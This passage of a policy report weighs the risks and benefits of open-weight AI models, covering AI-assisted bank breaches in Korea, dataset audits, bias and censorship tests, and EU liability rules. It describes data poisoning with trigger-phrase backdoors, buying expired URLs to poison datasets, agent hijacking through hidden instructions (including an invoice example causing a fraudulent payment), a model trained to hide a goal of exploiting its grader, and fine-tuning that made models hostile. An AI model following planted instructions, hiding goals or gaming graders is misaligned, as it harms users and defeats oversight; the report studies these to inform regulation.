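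OpenAI's 2025 experiment with gpt-oss came closer to measuring what a release adds. Even after hostile training, the model did worse overall than the closed o3, and it was only slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 on one group of biology tests. This was reassuring about one release in August 2025, when those models were near the frontier, but it is little evidence about the far larger open models of late 2026. Written tests also don't show whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work, obtain the materials and avoid detection.

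The capability gap gives no useful warning about sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented, because models that can make them have been public for years. The NTIA found in 2024 that open image generators added to this harm, and some are small enough to run on an ordinary home computer. A better image generator might add realism or speed, but withholding it would not remove the older ones. To assess a new release, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of the older models. They cannot do this by counting illegal images unless investigators also identify which model made them.

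### The Korean bank breaches

In the autumn of 2026, someone used AI agents to break into South Korean financial firms. The first cases came to light on 30 September, and by 14 October the country's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

The records contained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which identify South Koreans in official dealings. Regulators had found no evidence that the thieves took account or card numbers, although an earlier press report had mentioned credit card information. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, some of whose incomes and loan limits were exposed, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

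*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike traced attacks on Korean firms to servers whose files the attacker had left open to view. The attacker relied mainly on ARTEX, a free Chinese program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX directs a language model, in this case mainly DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running AI agents, and connected it in some sessions to GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, and in others to Grok 4.6, a closed model from xAI.

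In one exchange, the attacker asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups that buy stolen Korean data. Even this exchange is hard to interpret, because Claude Code can run on other companies' models and the published findings do not establish which model was used in every session.

#### Why the case is mixed evidence

The attacker probably never downloaded the open-weight model that did most of the attacker's work, so the case is weaker support for withholding weights than it first appears. CrowdStrike thought the attacker likely reached DeepSeek through a reseller of access to AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). A reseller can host an open model without its developer's permission, in which case openness would be part of the explanation. But it can also pass requests on to the developer's own service, which would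 exist even if the weights were secret.

The attacker's use of Grok raises a similar doubt. If DeepSeek had never published V4.1-Flash, the attacker might have given all the work to Grok or another closed model. That could have cost more or led to more refusals, and the company running the service might have closed the account. The records published so far do not show whether the attacker tried a closed model first and gave up on it.

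The banks' own weaknesses also contributed. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, including missing security updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. A competent human with older tools might have got into some of the same systems. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people hack "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). If the attacker was a novice, AI made possible a crime that would otherwise not have happened, but the attacker's skill is unknown. In one session the attacker asked for help writing a security researcher's résumé and gave inconsistent personal details.

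Regulators were still investigating whether one group carried out all the attacks, so the files CrowdStrike recovered may explain only some of the 16 breaches.

### Signs of misuse beyond Korea

Within weeks, CrowdStrike reported another case in which ARTEX and DeepSeek were used together. It said Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, had used them against more than 200 organisations. The group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). No government or victim had confirmed this account. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) adds that the group also used "another commercial LLM", so an open-weight model was again only one of the tools.

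In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It said these attacks had become cheaper largely because of freely available hacking programs, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new ability.

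Those findings are compatible, because a model can add to the harm without giving anyone a new technique if it lets the same people attack more targets or keep trying for longer.

The overall trend was less clear. Three weeks before it reported the rise, the NCSC said experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Attackers may be using AI for work they used to do by hand, in which case AI-assisted attacks could increase much faster than attacks as a whole.

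Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation, noted that GPT-5.5, a closed model, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as a forecast of harm. It is less reassuring about open models, because OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.5 and block its users.

The known cases are also a poor sample, and they probably underrepresent criminal use of locally run models, the kind of use that depends most on open weights. In both of CrowdStrike's investigations, the attackers had accidentally left their files exposed. A careful criminal who runs a model on a private machine leaves no account records with an AI company, and investigators may never learn which model was involved. The South Korean security firm Genians has found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used or experimented with locally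 run models.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models and also benefit from their low cost. In AISI's July tests, on tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A small company that could not afford to check all its software with a leading closed model might be able to do so with an open one.

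Open weights are especially useful to institutions that must keep their systems separate from the internet. South Korea's network separation rules limit banks' use of outside AI services. After the breaches, the government considered relaxing these rules so that banks could use more AI to defend themselves. A bank could also download a model and run it inside its own network.

AI is already helping software makers repair flaws. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. He did not say how much of this work used open models, and the largest software companies can obtain closed ones. The record number of repairs is therefore evidence that AI in general helps defenders, but only weak evidence for publishing model weights.

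Repairs also help only those who install them. ExploitBench gives a model both the flaw and the patch, which is roughly what an attacker has after a software company publishes an update. As models get better at this task, companies have less time to install updates before an attack arrives. The missing updates at Korean firms suggest that many would be too slow. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A bank that lets an AI agent change its payment system risks causing an outage, while a thief whose agent makes a mistake can usually try again.

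For now, open models are probably most useful to attackers who choose poorly protected targets and to defenders who already have capable security staff. Publishing weights does little for an organisation without the staff or money to act on what a model finds.

### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be incident records that name the model. Investigators would need to record the exact version, what it did at each stage of the attack, and whether the attacker ran it privately, bought access from its developer or went through a reseller. They would also need to record whether the attacker had removed its safeguards and whether a closed model had refused the same work. The records should cover a representative sample of incidents, so that careless attackers do not dominate them, and should include attacks without AI.

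Such records would still not show what would have happened without the open model, but controlled trials could help show this. Researchers could randomly assign people of similar skill to three groups and have them all attack the same simulated network. One group would work without AI, another would use a closed model with its normal safeguards, and the third would use an open-weight model that does not refuse requests.

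Suppose 4% of the people with no AI succeeded, 9% of those with a closed model and 15% of those with an open model. The open model would add 11 percentage points compared with no AI, but openness itself would account for only the 6-point difference between the open and closed models. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 460 people in each of the two AI groups. Trials in biology would have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, which makes their results harder to apply to real weapons.

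Trials cannot show how many more people will attempt a crime once a model is public. To estimate that, researchers could compare attacks before and after a developer publishes a model's weights, especially if the model was first available as a service. Kimi K3 allowed such a comparison, but only for eleven days. The rise in attacks since September is harder to interpret, because ARTEX and cheap open models spread during the same period. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare attacks that paired ARTEX with an open model to attacks that paired it with a closed one.

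## Whether openness makes training data, bias and reliability easier to check

The Korean bank breaches involved deliberate misuse. Regulators also worry that people who use a model honestly will get wrong facts or unfair decisions from it. Openness can help outsiders find such faults. The weights let them test how a model behaves, but they need the training data to examine what it learned from.

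Suppose a housing charity's chatbot keeps quoting English law to tenants in Wales. Anyone who can query the model can discover the mistake, but only someone with the training data can tell whether Welsh housing law was missing, out of date or heavily outnumbered by English documents, each of which needs a different fix. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* uses separate terms for these two kinds of access, calling a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices.

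### What makes training data good

A dataset can do well in one respect and badly in another. Auditors look at four things in particular:

- **Accuracy:** the documents are correct, and any labels match what they describe.
- **Coverage:** the data include enough of the languages, places and groups of people that the model will serve.
- **Provenance:** someone can establish where each document came from and how the developer changed it.
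- **Lawfulness:** the developer had the right to collect and use the material, including personal information and copyrighted work.

Testing a model's answers gives some information about the accuracy and coverage of its training data. For example, a model that writes poor Welsh was probably trained on little Welsh text. The answers rarely reveal the data's provenance or lawfulness, unless the model repeats a document word for word.

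### What audits of published datasets have found

In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text used to train several language models. They found machine-translated text and questions from tests that developers use to evaluate their models. They also found that C4's makers had deleted every page containing a word on a banned list, which removed text by and about minority groups more often than other text. Someone who could only test a model trained on C4 might have noticed that its answers about gay people's lives lacked detail, but could not have traced this to the list.

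The best-known discovery was in LAION-5B, a list of web links to almost 6 billion captioned images that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it linked to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse. He could not lawfully look at them, so he relied largely on software that compares the digital fingerprints of images with those of known abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

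Thiel could not have done this if LAION had kept its list private. Companies with closed image generators may have trained them on the same web pages without anyone outside knowing. But the discovery came 21 months after LAION published the dataset, even though researchers had found pornography in a smaller LAION dataset in 2021. In those 21 months, anyone could follow the links, and developers trained models that could not be corrected by cleaning the dataset.

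### How much developers disclose

The *Openness Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, rates data and weights separately and awards up to 18 points, converted to a scale of 100. In December 2026, the Olmo models shared the top score of 89 with Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, and K2 Think V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi (no relation to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The developers of all these models share the full data used for the original training and later adjustments. The models lost points only because the terms on some of the data require users to credit the source.

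Ai2 also offers a tool that searches Olmo's training data for passages that appear word for word in the model's answers. If Olmo states a wrong date, a user may be able to find the web page that contains it. A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that the model took its answer from that page.

Apertus shows that a fully open model can respect some people's wishes about their data. Its developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, including copies made before the request. They also excluded a small share of the words in each passage from what the model had to learn, which makes the passage harder to memorise. About 40% of the training text is in languages other than English, and outsiders can check that figure.

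Most open-weight releases are far less informative. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* page, which documents an open-weight model from 2025, lists Moonshot's methods for both collecting and labelling its training data as "Undisclosed".

#### Open and closed developers compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, 20 of which concern data. Companies get credit, for example, for naming their five main sources of licensed material, stating the mix of languages, or giving outsiders access to the data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because the researchers had made the requirements stricter. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, as in 2024, when the average score for that subject was 34%, according to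 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

Developers of open-weight models averaged about 50 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), compared with about 35 for closed developers. But IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for the whole difference. DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26, and Meta scored about as low.

The index counts IBM and AI21 Labs as open developers and Writer and Amazon as closed ones, but all four sell mainly to businesses. Without them, the open developers average 30 and the closed ones about 28. Business customers who want to know what they are buying may therefore influence disclosure more than a decision to publish weights does. This explanation is plausible, but 13 companies are too few to confirm it.

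The index also measures what companies say about themselves, so a company could get credit for describing its data without letting anyone confirm the description. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach because developers know their technology best, but others should be able to check their claims.

### Copyright and personal data

Developers have strong reasons to keep their training data private. In 2020 EleutherAI published a training collection called the Pile, which included the text of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site. Because the collection was public, a journalist could identify many of the books in 2023, and authors used the information in lawsuits. Companies that had not disclosed their data were harder to sue. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over its use of books, which discourages other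 developers from publishing lists of what they have copied.

A developer can avoid this conflict by using only material that it may lawfully share. EleutherAI and its partners tried this in 2025 with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. Two small models trained on it, with 7 billion parameters each, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. But those Llama models were already two years old or more, and nobody has built a leading model using only such material.

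Personal information is a harder problem, because openness can both help to reveal leaks and cause them. Models memorise some of their training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to repeat more than 10,000 passages from its training data, including people's contact details, for about $200. They did this partly by asking it to repeat a single word forever, until it stopped and began to output memorised text instead.

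Nasr and colleagues also tested models whose training data was public, so they could search that data to check whether a suspicious passage came from it. For ChatGPT, they had to assemble a huge collection of web text and look for matches, so they could miss anything that OpenAI had obtained elsewhere. Publishing training data makes it much easier to measure how much a model has memorised, but it also gives everyone the original letters and addresses, which are easier to read in the dataset than to extract from a model.

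Regulators have options between full publication and secrecy. A developer could let accredited auditors search the training data in a secure room, or offer a search tool so people can check whether their own name or work is in it. The EU requires a public summary, which is less useful for tracing a particular fault. None of these options requires the developer to publish the model's weights.

### Planted documents

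A dataset may also contain documents planted to corrupt the model. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data they had poisoned. Each planted document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of all four sizes produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

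The largest model had read more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, so the researchers had expected that an attacker might need far more documents to affect it. But the planted text affected it despite making up only 0.00016% of its training data. Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless fault, and the experiment does not show whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as writing insecure code for one customer, or whether that number would be enough for models a hundred times larger.

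Publishing a dataset can help attackers as well as auditors. A collection like LAION-5B consists of web addresses, some of which expire. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired addresses from a published list and change what later developers would download. They could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image collections for about $60. Dataset makers can guard against this by publishing a digital fingerprint of every file, so that developers can tell if the contents have changed.

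Auditors who have the data can look for strange repetitions, but 250 documents among hundreds of millions are easy to miss. Those who have only the weights must guess the back door's trigger or look for traces of it inside the model. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that US officials fear hidden back doors in Chinese models, though no solid evidence has established that any exist. People can search DeepSeek's published weights for a back door, but DeepSeek cannot prove by publishing them that there is none.

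### What the weights add to a test for bias

Outsiders can test closed models for many kinds of bias. In 2024 Bloomberg reporters, using only an ordinary account, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rank job applicants who differed only in their names. For some jobs, the model put applicants with names common among Black Americans at the top less often than others.

Access to a model's weights makes tests for bias more precise and easier to repeat. Suppose a model approves an applicant's loan 62% of the time, but only 58% when the same application carries a different name. A tester who sees only "yes" or "no" would need about 2,300 answers for each name to detect the difference reliably. Someone with the weights can read the two probabilities directly. The advantage is smaller with models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning varies from one run to the next. Some services also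 disclose probabilities to customers.

A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it halfway through a study or retire it before a court hears a case about it. Researchers with the weights can also look inside the model for features that respond to an applicant's name, suppress them, and see whether the decision changes. This can show how the model produces a biased answer, but not which training documents caused the bias.

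Few people who want to test a model can make full use of this. To test a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, a civil rights group would have to use a hosting company, much as it would use a closed developer's service.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

Governments can use open weights to examine a foreign model without asking its developer. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it ran the model on rented chips. It began by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up.

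CAISI began in September 2025 with three earlier DeepSeek models, which it compared with four American models, including the open-weight gpt-oss. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. For each question, it measured what percentage of the party's talking points, taken from a list, the model's answer agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. The model was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic, and an American company that tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem.

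The tests have a political side. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI looked for the Chinese government's narratives but not for any other government's. Sceptics can download the same models and check the results if they have comparable test questions.

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) comes close to such a check. In April 2026, CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, asked four Chinese open-weight models the same 40 questions about 37 countries, including Taiwan, on topics from food to human rights. Claude then rated each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China had displaced the country in question. The table shows the share of answers rated 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics, excluding Taiwan.

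| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi first discussed Australia, then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The effect depended much more on the topic than on the country. Questions about culture or most economic matters got normal answers.

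CEIAS asked each question once in each language and had another AI model rate the answers, but not for factual accuracy. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosting companies can add their own instructions. Chinese chatbot services also use separate software to block some questions and answers. Public weights let researchers test a model without these instructions and filters. A study that CEIAS cites did this with DeepSeek's R1 and found that the censorship was in the model itself.

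Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CEIAS describes a test in which CrowdStrike asked R1 to write programs. About 19% were insecure, and severe flaws became up to 50% more likely if the request mentioned a sensitive subject, for instance by saying the program was for use in Tibet. CrowdStrike could measure the effect, but without the training data it could only speculate about the cause.

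### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads while it works. For example, an agent summarising a manager's inbox might find a message with instructions to forward her passwords. Hijacking harms the user, so she has good reason to keep the model's defences in place, unlike a criminal who wants to remove its refusals.

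To measure how often AI agents follow malicious instructions, CAISI has used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tools for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, plants a malicious one in the material the agent has to read, and checks whether the agent carries it out. In the 2025 evaluation, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow the malicious instructions. In the simulation, they sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and gave away login details.

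A buyer cannot tell from the ratio alone how often this happens. A rate twelve times higher could be 12% or 96%, depending on whether the lower rate is 1% or 8%. The result also does not show that openness weakens a model's defences, because the developer trains those defences before deciding whether to publish the model. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Regulators would learn more from each model's own results than from whether its weights are public.

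### Whether fine-tuning corrects bias or adds it

People who find a bias in an open-weight model can try to fix it themselves. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the Chinese government censors, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics. The fix worked in Perplexity's tests, but later that year Can Rager and colleagues found that some of the censorship returned when a smaller version was quantised to save memory. A correction that works in the published version may therefore fail in the copy a customer runs.

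Another approach is to train a new model on a censored model's answers. Albergotti describes an experiment in which CTGT, an American AI company, used the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a model designed for financial work. The experiment was purely for research, and the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese ones. CTGT gave DeepSeek's model and the new model 152 pairs of questions, each made up of a question on a subject sensitive in China and a similar one that did not mention China. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed.

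The result is encouraging for companies that want to build on cheap Chinese models, but it covers only one pair of models, and CTGT cannot explain why the censorship did not carry over. Alex Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that a model can pass on hidden preferences even through meaningless strings of numbers, mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model. A company that fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights directly may therefore not get CTGT's result.

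Fine-tuning can also introduce unexpected faults. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Some then gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but it also appeared in open-weight models. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records might similarly change how the model treats some patients, so it would have to repeat its tests for bias afterwards. If the model is open-weight, the hospital can compare the original and adapted versions on its own computers.

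### Whether open-weight models guess more

Reliability is easier to compare, because testers can put the same questions to open and closed models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI system wrote them from authoritative sources. A model may decline to answer, so the test can measure how often it guesses. The company calls this the hallucination rate:

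hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gives 10 wrong answers and declines the other 30, its rate is 10 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 25%. The table combines results for models from spring and summer 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the DeepSeek figures in April and the Kimi figures in July. The closed models' figures come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

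| Model | Access | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 36% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 96% |

The open-weight models average 70% and the closed ones 57%, but both groups vary so much that these averages are of little use. Every closed model in the table has an open-weight counterpart within eight percentage points. Knowing who made a model would help a buyer more than knowing whether its weights are public.

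Results from the autumn support the same conclusion. On a revised version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models and, in November, 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although all three are closed. Such differences most likely come from how developers reward guessing during training, which need not depend on how they release the model. For example, Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3 ten days before Moonshot published the weights, and publication did not change the model's knowledge.

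A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model reliable, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, 1%, but it is small enough for a phone and would be a poor choice as a source of facts. The measure can also make an improvement look like a decline. Kimi K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6, but its hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39%. Wrong answers rose only slightly as a share of all questions, from about 26% to 28%.

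Closed models answer more of the test's questions correctly than open ones, probably because they are more capable in general. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly on the same version as Kimi K3, which answered 46%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised version with 79%.

#### Could the models have seen the questions before?

A model trained on a test's questions will seem more reliable than it is. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Outsiders can look for the overlap if the data is public, as Dodge and colleagues did with the C4 dataset.

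Testers can partly check whether models have learned the test questions, even without access to the training data. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions secret and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the published ones. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, so there was little sign that models had learned the published questions. However, every tester would have to keep some questions secret, and most of the scores that developers advertise come from public tests.

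#### The same weights at different hosts

The reliability of an open-weight model depends partly on who runs it, because many companies can host the same weights and not all of them do it well. To save money or time, a host may compress the model or cut off its reasoning early. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the official weights of three models on its own machines and compared the results with those of commercial hosts. On a test of whether a model can use other software correctly, gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on Artificial Analysis's machines and 22% at some hosts. On difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored at most half as high at the worst hosts as on Artificial Analysis's machines. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Artificial Analysis's results.

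A regulator that approved an open-weight model after testing one copy therefore could not assume that the public would get the same quality. But Artificial Analysis could detect the problem only because the weights were public and it could run its own copy to compare. Customers of a closed model usually deal with fewer hosts, but they have no original to compare with if the developer quietly switches to a cheaper version.

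### An experiment to separate data from weights

An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much access matters. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to score well by exploiting mistakes in the system that graded its answers. Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three that had the weights and the training data discovered the goal. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and did not discover it.

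Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which made the difference. Regulators need to know, since a developer can show its data to auditors without releasing the weights to everyone. A larger trial could separate their effects. Researchers would train one model on data containing twenty known faults, such as a neglected dialect, a batch of private letters, a planted trigger and the answers to a well-known test. They would train a matching model without the faults to detect false alarms. They would then randomly assign several teams to each of four kinds of access.

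The results might look like this invented example:

| Access | Average number of the 20 faults found |
|---|---|
| Service only | 6 |
| Weights | 8 |
| Service and training data | 14 |
| Weights and training data | 16 |

Here, access to the data would add eight discoveries and access to the weights only two. Lawmakers who wanted better scrutiny would then do more good by giving auditors the data than by encouraging developers to publish weights. If the figures were reversed, the case for open-weight release would be much stronger. The researchers should also record whether each team could explain and repair the faults, because a team might find a bias through the service and still be unable to remove it.

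Ai2 and the developers of Apertus already publish the data and code that such a trial would start from. The main costs would be the auditors' time and the computing needed to train the two models.

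## Who answers for a model once its weights are public

When auditors find a fault in a model, someone has to correct it, warn the model's users and compensate anyone it has harmed. The developer of a closed model can do most of this itself. Publishing the weights spreads the work among companies that may not know of one another. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, often in several countries.

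### Six tasks and who can do them

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting | The developer | The developer for the original training, and each modifier for its own changes |
| Monitoring use | The developer, through its service | Each company that runs the model, for its own users; nobody for private copies |
| Reporting incidents | The developer and its business customers | Whoever runs the model; the developer knows only what others tell it |
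| Correcting a fault | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer can publish a fix, but each holder of a copy decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer | A host can delete its copy and a business can stop using its own; nobody can recall the rest |
| Compensating victims | The developer or the business that used the model | Usually the business that used the model, if the victim can identify it |

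Documentation is the easiest of these tasks to keep up after a release, because the developer can finish most of it beforehand. But it does not always stay with the model. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified versions. The licence may also be hard to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that copyright requires a human author, so courts may decide that it does not protect weights. A developer that relied on copyright to enforce its licence would then need another legal basis, such as contract.

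Developers can still monitor a released model indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest examining altered versions on public sites and looking for patterns of abuse on similar closed services. This may reveal a new kind of fraud, but it will not show who is committing it with a private copy.

### From the laboratory to the bank's customer

Suppose a Canadian laboratory trains a language model with 50 billion parameters and publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. A software firm in Lyon fine-tunes it on banking conversations, renames it TellerPro and uploads it to a hosting platform. A bank in Dublin downloads TellerPro and builds an assistant that can read customers' documents and make payments.

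The firm's training data was harmless, but the training weakened the model's resistance to hidden instructions, and nobody repeated the laboratory's tests. A customer uploads an invoice and asks for a summary. The assistant follows instructions written in invisible text in the file and sends €9,000 to a fraudster.

The bank can limit the damage fastest, by switching off the assistant and checking its records for other victims. If it reports the fault, the firm can publish a corrected TellerPro and the platform can put a warning on the old version. Other banks that have downloaded the old version will be protected only if they see the warning. The laboratory may not hear about the fault, because its name is no longer on the product. Yet other adaptations of its model may have the same weakness.

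The customer can get her money back most easily. Under EU payments law, the bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and she doesn't need to know which model it used. If the bank bought a support contract, it may be able to recover the money from the firm, but the Apache licence disclaims warranties and most liability as far as the law allows. The loss will probably stay with the bank, which could have prevented it cheaply by asking customers to confirm each payment.

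This outcome fits BSA's call to regulate conduct instead of releases, but only because there is a bank to hold responsible.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Canadian laboratory is the provider here because it developed the model and put it on the market, even though someone else's platform hosts the files. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the firm in Lyon would become a provider too if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

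The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a numerical threshold for this test. They assume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. If the laboratory used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations.

Engineers estimate training computing by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For a model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives 3 × 10²⁴. The same formula shows how several changes to the model would compare with the line:

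| Change | Tokens | Operations | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty small steps of training to remove refusals | 400,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00001% |
| The firm's banking conversations | 100 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% |
| As much hostile training as in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.009% |
| A large course of training in new languages | 3.4 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁴ | 102% |

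Of the four changes, only the language training uses enough computing to make someone a provider, though it may be the least dangerous. Someone could remove the model's refusals millions of times without reaching that threshold.

The rule also depends on how much the original developer discloses. If the firm does not know the laboratory's figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for a model without systemic risk at a third of 10²³ operations. This is about thirty times lower, so companies that build on a model can take on duties because the laboratory did not disclose its figure. The dangerous changes in the table fall below even this lower threshold.

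The European Commission set a high threshold so that most developers could adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Without a threshold, even a student who taught a model Breton would have to prepare documentation for the authorities. A developer whose changes exceed the threshold generally has to document only those changes and the new training data. The firm in Lyon could therefore have complied fully without testing whether its model still resisted hidden instructions.

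The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will still assess cases individually, so it could conclude that a small change had significantly increased a model's systemic risk. For ordinary firms, a more useful criterion would be whether a model does worse on its developer's published safety tests after the change. Rerunning those tests would probably have exposed TellerPro's weakness. This criterion would not catch people who remove safeguards on purpose, since they would not report the results.

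The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. The bank built the assistant, so it may have duties as the provider of a system even though it is not the provider of the model.

### Who has to pay

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, without the victim having to prove negligence. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

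The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model on a public website is therefore not liable under it. But a company that builds the volunteer's model into a product and sells that product is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work.

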